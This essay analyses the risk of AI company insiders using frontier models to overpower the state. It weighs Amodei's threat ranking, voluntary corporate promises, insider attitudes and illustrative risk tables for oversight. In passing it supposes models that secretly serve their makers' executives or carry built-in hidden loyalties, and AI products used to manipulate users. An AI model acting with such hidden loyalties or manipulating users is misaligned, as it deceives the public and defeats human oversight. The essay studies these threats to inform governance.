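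Courts bind companies today, often more tightly than they bind presidents, but they would not bind a company that had overpowered the state, because judges rely on the state to enforce their rulings. A president who defies a court may also get away with it for a while, but he breaks the law that gives him his authority, so officials and soldiers have a reason to stop obeying him. A company executive who seized power would have no legal authority to govern in the first place, and would be acting unlawfully from the first use of force.

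These differences matter less to people abroad. Brazilians cannot vote in American elections, so an American government and an American company both look to them like rulers they did not choose. A company could therefore borrow a defence of American dominance almost unchanged if it relied mainly on good aims, but would find it much harder to borrow one that relied on lasting limits, credible promises and consent. Advocates who call the dominant power benevolent without explaining what would restrain it make dominance by a company easier to defend, probably without meaning to.

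In a post on 25 November, Amodei wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (quoted in Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). This principle rules out government by a company, however well it would govern. It also creates a difficulty for his coalition of democracies, because a country pressured to accept terms it did not write could appeal to self-determination too.

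### Three governments a company might face

Even if the government is elected and respects the limits on its power, a company's leaders might think it slow, badly informed about AI, or careless about safety, and they might be right. They could then publish their evidence, lobby Congress, go to court or decline to sell to the government. Knowing more than the government is a reason for others to listen to them, but it doesn't give them the right to overrule it. The argument for a dominant company fails in this case, because a takeover would replace elected officials with company leaders whom voters cannot remove.

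The case is harder when a government is dismantling the limits on its power. If it ignores judges and prevents fair elections, the claims about voters and courts are no longer true of it, so the argument no longer supports its dominance. But those claims are still not true of the company, and a government that loses its right to rule does not pass that right to whoever has the next most powerful tools. Insiders might reply that they would rule less cruelly, and that this should be enough in an emergency. They could be right in a particular case, but there would usually be other ways to resist, through Congress, state governments, rival companies and allied countries. Insiders who had just defeated the government would also have little reason to give power back.

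They could also easily misjudge the government. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments are dismantling their limits, and that insiders recognise 90 per cent of these but wrongly condemn 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 governments, they would condemn 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of their condemnations would be wrong. People who stood to gain power from a guilty verdict would probably be wrong more often.

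The hardest case is a company that is ordered to hand its models to such a government. If the executives obey, the government gains tools it lacked, and nobody can take them back. The executives have good reason to refuse, and they can justify refusing without the case for dominance, because refusing to help with a wrong doesn't mean claiming a right to govern.

A court might nevertheless uphold the order. Executives who still refused would be practising civil disobedience and would have to accept the consequences, which could include prison or the loss of the company. If they used their models to escape those consequences by force or deception, they would be taking power themselves. The distinction is clear in principle but could be hard to maintain. The court might have lost its independence, and executives who believed it had would be tempted to decide for themselves which rulings to obey.

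Refusal also leaves the same few people in control of the models. The company could make its position safer by opening itself to outside inspection or sharing control with more than one government. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. According to Obsolete, he then said he meant joint oversight more than a handover, and that it would be "the work of years". Governments would therefore have to begin long before any crisis, while the company could still choose its partners and the public could still object.

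### Why Amodei ranks AI companies fourth

Amodei's January essay lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, in order of severity. He judges them by their access to AI, the political power they start with, and any history of repression. AI companies come fourth, just below undemocratic countries that host large data centres.

Amodei sees AI companies themselves as a risk, which he calls "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. These companies own large data centres, train the best models and understand them better than anyone else, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people through their products every day. They mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Building much of what a company would need for an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least extremely suspicious. Amodei thinks some of it would still be possible, such as using its products to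 manipulate its users.

thezvi finds it "curious" that companies rank below autocracies with no frontier models of their own. He also argues that if an AI could take over, so could whoever controlled it. Amodei would probably answer that controlling a model is not enough, because the state still has the army, the police and the public's obedience. That would be a good answer about companies as they are in 2026.

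The argument is less convincing for a company that has AI as capable as Amodei expects. Such a system could do much of the work of ministries and intelligence services, so lacking them would hinder the company less. The law would also deter the company less if the state could no longer enforce it. Legitimacy is the only item on Amodei's list that better AI cannot supply, although propaganda might produce an imitation. If his other forecasts are right, companies should rise in his ranking as their models improve.

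Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control companies this powerful. He suggests that they might publicly promise not to do certain things:

- build or stockpile military hardware privately
- let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability
- use their AI products as propaganda to shift public opinion in the company's favour.

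A promise about military hardware is the easiest for outsiders to check, because factories and weapons are hard to hide. A promise about propaganda is harder to check, since a model can tell each user something different. The promise about computing power matters most for insiders, but it would have to set a fixed limit that did not grow with the company. A company might instead forbid anyone to use more than 1 per cent of its computing power without a colleague's approval. If it could run a million copies of its best model, 1 per cent would be 10,000 copies. If it could run 10 billion, the top of the range that Davidson and colleagues estimate for 2030, 1 per cent would be 100 million copies, a larger workforce than most countries have.

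All three promises would be voluntary, so a board could withdraw them. Publishing them would at least make a withdrawal visible, and writing them into corporate governance, as Amodei suggests, would slow the process of withdrawing them.

The law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would not fill this gap. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes mandatory outside testing of the most capable models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but this power "must be scoped" to those areas to prevent political favouritism. A model that secretly served its maker's executives might pass all four tests. The narrow scope is a sensible protection against a president who wants to punish a company, but it leaves the public unprotected against the fourth threat on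 Amodei's list.

### What insiders are known to think

Very little evidence exists about whether people inside AI companies would attempt or support a takeover. No one appears to have published a survey of them on this question. They have mostly written and spoken to reporters about two other dangers, that AI will escape human control and that people will willingly hand control to it.

The closest evidence is about people willingly handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who say some employees agree that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. A lawsuit also revealed an old product presentation with a slide that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a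 box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called the report absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his full post, in which he pointed out that he had already opposed AI laboratories "usurping power", and wrote that this opposition covers a laboratory that seizes power and gives it to AI. He wrote that he rejects government by AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage.

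A few anonymous sources and one slide cannot show what most people at a large company believe, and a chief executive would deny such a plan whether or not it existed. Dean Ball told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and that some people there welcome it, but Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, a competitor. In *AI #196*, thezvi disagrees with those who say that Anthropic plans a handover, and thinks the company has no plan.

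Handing authority to an AI is different from taking it for oneself, but the two could be hard to tell apart in practice because whoever trained the AI would have shaped how it decides. An insider who sincerely believed the company's model would govern better than people do might help put it in charge without thinking of this as a private takeover. Evidence about handovers is therefore somewhat relevant to the risk of a company takeover, though it doesn't show how many insiders want power for themselves.

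However, in February 2026 one researcher left Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to superintelligence. Some who stayed have also voiced concerns. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei told CNN that he was uneasy about a few private companies controlling such systems, and that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

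It is mildly reassuring that some insiders will criticise their employers openly. But these statements do not show what anyone would do with a real opportunity to take power, and someone planning to do so would probably not disclose it in an interview.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that a small number of committed employees can influence how a company develops AI, because the work needs many people. It adds that leaders control the budgets, and that when people resign, others replace them, often people with similar ideas. Whether the replacements really do have similar ideas matters considerably. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers would refuse an improper order, and that carrying it out takes five researchers picked at random. The chance that at least one of the five would refuse is about 42 per cent. If five of the ten objectors resign and people who would obey take their jobs,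 the chance falls to about 23 per cent. A resignation can alert the public, but it may also remove someone who would have refused later.

### How talk of a dominant state could raise the risk

Ruling other people without their agreement normally sounds shameful. If presidents and executives describe unilateral dominance as the responsible choice, an ambitious insider gets a respectable way to talk about it, and a conscientious one may start to see it as a duty. Bertrand Russell, who was no tyrant, recommended threatening the Soviet Union with war because he believed time was running out. Someone in a laboratory who believed that the next few months would settle the future could use the same reasoning to justify threatening a president. Nobody has measured how often people reason this way, so the size of the effect is a guess.

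A race also rewards secrecy and speed. Davidson and colleagues warn that chief executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the most advanced systems for the sake of security or productivity. Competition with China makes both reasons easier to accept. Mills reports that companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. Holding back a dangerous model may well be right, but it leaves a few insiders with a better system than anyone outside can use or examine.

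The state would become more dependent on a few companies. Amodei wrote in January that AI data centres already accounted for a substantial share of American economic growth, which ties the interests of politicians to those of the companies. He thought this had made the companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government extremely opposed to regulation. If American military superiority also depended on those companies, officials would find it even harder to discipline them.

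That dependence could give a company power over the state even if it never seized power. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Amodei put Elon Musk's wealth at about $700 billion and thinks AI could create fortunes of several trillion. He worries that a small group this rich could effectively control government policy, while ordinary citizens lost their influence because the economy no longer needed their work. Every step in that process could be legal, so laws against coups would do little to prevent it.

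Company insiders might also claim the state's role for themselves if the state seemed unfit for it. A person who believes that someone must dominate, and then loses faith in the president, can either give up that belief or look for another candidate. Anthropic did not try to govern when the Pentagon demanded tools that the company thought too dangerous to give it. But people at every AI company could see that dispute, and someone less scrupulous could conclude from it that their own company should dominate instead of the state.

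### How it could lower the risk

Advocates of a dominant democracy say it should hold power because voters elect its leaders. An insider who used their argument to defend a dominant company would have to leave out its main justification, and colleagues would notice. In public debate, too, people mostly cite the danger of AI as a reason for state control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to "oligarchs". On the right, some Republicans who once attacked socialism now welcome federal stakes in private companies, a change that Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks.

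The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes this line of thought, and says that every revolution in information technology brings calls for central management or public ownership. Its objection to state control does not support rule by a company either, because a company that governed the country would be the most centralised arrangement of all.

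Treating AI as a strategic weapon would also bring security vetting and surveillance into the laboratories, which would make it harder for an engineer to misuse a model unnoticed. But security services mostly look for people who might help a foreign country. A loyal American executive with no debts or foreign contacts would pass an ordinary background check, regardless of any plans for the company's models. Vetting would help against private insiders only if someone were also assigned to watch the company's leaders.

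A government with its own capable AI would be better able to resist any private bid for dominance. Insiders would have less reason to try if they expected to face comparable systems run by people they did not control. This protection would be weak if the government's models came from the same company, since its staff might have built hidden loyalties into them. Buying models from several suppliers would be safer, as would having a public laboratory that could examine them.

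### When the effects cancel out

The overall risk from insiders is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed. The figures below are invented, and only the proportions between them matter. The starting figures are a 2 per cent chance of an attempt and a 20 per cent chance that it succeeds.

| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
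| Before any talk of dominance | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Talk of dominance, with strong oversight | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Talk of dominance, without oversight | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Talk of dominance, no oversight, and more computing power for insiders | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |

If the framing doubles the chance that insiders try, but oversight cuts their chance of success to a quarter of what it was, the total risk halves. Without the oversight, it doubles. In the last row, where a national project has pooled the country's chips under unchecked insiders, the risk is four times its starting level. The total risk falls only if oversight reduces the chance of success by a larger factor than the framing increases the chance of an attempt.

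The table treats the two chances as independent, which probably understates the benefit of oversight. People are less likely to attempt something they expect to fail at, so good oversight should also discourage attempts.

It is too optimistic about timing, because talk can spread in weeks while inspectors, laws and secure logs take years to put in place. Suppose the yearly risk doubles for two years before oversight begins, then falls to half its original level for three. The five-year total would be 2 × 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the original yearly risk, compared with 5 if nothing had changed. With three years of delay and two of oversight, it would be 7. The delay has already begun, because American officials talk about AI in terms of winning while the controls that the leading companies accepted in September 2026 are voluntary.

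Congress could shorten it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs of very large majorities for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for mandatory incident reports to Congress, and for "kill switches". Whistleblower protection would probably help most against private insiders, because an employee who could report a problem safely would not have to choose between resigning and staying silent. The president could veto such a bill, and supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so if they all voted for the bill, it would still need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.
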